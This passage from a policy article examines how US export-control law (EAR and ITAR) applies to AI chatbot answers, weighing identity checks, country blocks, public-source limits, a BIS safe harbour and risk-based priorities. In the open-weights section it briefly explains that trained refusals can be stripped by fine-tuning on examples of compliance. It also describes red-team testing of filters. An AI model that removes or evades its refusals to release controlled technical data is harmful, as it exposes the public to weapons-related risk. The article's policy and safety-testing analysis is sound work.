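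**Identity checks.** The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the June order against Anthropic, says that services do not usually ask for nationality at sign-up, that users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and that an American can forward an answer to a foreigner. A passport check would establish the user's nationality, but the ITAR would also require the company to ask about every citizenship the user has ever held. Forwarding matters less to the company, because the person who forwards the answer is then an exporter.

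An identity check does not establish whether an answer is controlled, and it may make the company's position worse. If the company knows that a customer is Russian and sends him a listed process anyway, it can no longer argue that it did not know where the process was going. Identity checks therefore make most sense for the few users who want help with subjects on the short list. Anthropic's verification programmes already work this way for cybersecurity and the life sciences, though they assess whether the user has a legitimate purpose, not whether she needs an export licence.

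Companies need country blocks anyway to comply with sanctions. But blocking Iran and North Korea does not affect the Brazilian student in Texas or her family's foundry. To satisfy the hot-section rule through country blocks alone, a company would have to block every country except the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain, and it would still have foreign users inside those countries.

**Public sources.** A model could be limited to summarising pages it can link to when it answers sensitive technical questions. The company could then show that the information was published, which would take it outside the EAR unless an exception applied, such as the one for machine-ready gun files. Under the ITAR, a link to a website might not be enough. The foundry with the failed castings would lose the most, because it wants a diagnosis that nobody has written down. The model would still need ordinary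 safety rules, because the answer about garden chemicals also comes from public sources.

The short list is the best starting point for a general chatbot. The company could add identity checks for users who need to go beyond it, and restrict the model to public sources on neighbouring subjects where a new answer is most likely to cross a threshold. The model would still send some controlled answers abroad, such as the advice about the bracket, because no policy that leaves it useful would prevent all of them.

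### Refusals in open weights

The developer of an open model has fewer options. Identity checks, country blocks and separate filters all run on the developer's servers, so they aren't included when someone downloads the model. Trained refusals are included, but they are easy to remove. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights using examples of good behaviour, but leaves the knowledge behind the refused answers in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can adjust them again using examples of the model complying, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

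Meta's ban on ITAR-related use has the same limitation. Meta can sue a user who breaks the licence, but it cannot see what people type into a copy of Llama on their own computers.

A more durable method is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A developer that deleted every document about military engines would stop its model from reciting a controlled manual, but the model might still work out new blade settings from ordinary metallurgy. Users who had the missing material could also train it back in.

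American law gives developers little reason to filter their training data. Once a company posts a model's weights, the EAR generally stop applying to them, whether or not the company removed anything from the data first. Developers that do filter do so for safety or reputation.

### Guidance, a safe harbour and priorities

Companies cannot settle most of this alone, because only the government can say which answers it cares about. Just Security calls for BIS and DDTC to publish guidance with help from the intelligence agencies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has the technical staff to test models. Useful guidance would specify whether the deployer is the exporter, when a new combination of public facts no longer counts as public, and what a company must do once it finds a controlled answer in its logs.

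Guidance alone could leave developers worse off. Criminal liability depends on wilfulness, and a company can now say in good faith that it did not think a model's answer was an export. If BIS announced that such answers are exports and did nothing else, companies would lose that argument and take on a duty that no filter can fully meet. Some would respond by making their models refuse whole subjects.

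For that reason guidance should come with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from penalties if it takes certain steps. Just Security does not spell out such a rule, but it argues that demanding zero failures is unrealistic and that developers should have incentives to build strong controls. BIS might, for example, agree not to penalise a missed answer if the company had:

- tested its model on the subjects that BIS considers most serious;
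- run a filter that met a published standard for those subjects;
- investigated suspicious accounts;
- reported serious failures promptly.

Under such a rule, a company might pass the official test and ignore every danger the test doesn't cover. BIS could reduce that risk by keeping the test questions secret and changing them often, and by denying protection to a company that knew about a particular leak and did nothing. The rule would also need the State Department's agreement. A developer often cannot tell whether a question about an engine falls under the EAR or the ITAR, so protection from BIS alone would cover only some of its mistakes.

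The safe harbour should also cover testing, so that companies do not risk export violations when they test the filters meant to prevent them. Testing a filter involves trying to make the model produce the answers the filter is meant to stop, and many of the people best qualified to do that are foreign. Lawfare points out that the ITAR's few exemptions generally do not apply to biological agents, so even an informal talk with a foreign colleague about how a model might help weaponise anthrax can cause legal trouble.

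The proposal to set priorities by risk is the most valuable of the three, because it would bring export law closer to what models can do. Just Security suggests strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for broad categories of dual-use items, taking into account what foreign models already offer. In the filter example, most of the 99,999 wrong refusals come from covering every listed subject at once. If the filter examined only the 50,000 answers a day that concerned missiles, enrichment and similar subjects, the same 1 percent error rate would produce about 500 wrong refusals.

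Critics could object that this leaves real controls unenforced, and that an adversary can combine many modest pieces of advice into something formidable. The objection is fair when a customer asks a thousand questions about one military engine. Companies can look for that pattern across an account more easily than they can classify each reply, so the priorities should cover sustained projects as well as individual answers.

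Officials also need better evidence before they set a standard. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants BIS to run a pilot that tests several models on realistic data sheets and unusual items. The institute's main aim is faster licensing, but the pilot would also measure how often software misclassifies technical information, and on which subjects. This would give BIS some basis for deciding how many mistakes a careful company may make.
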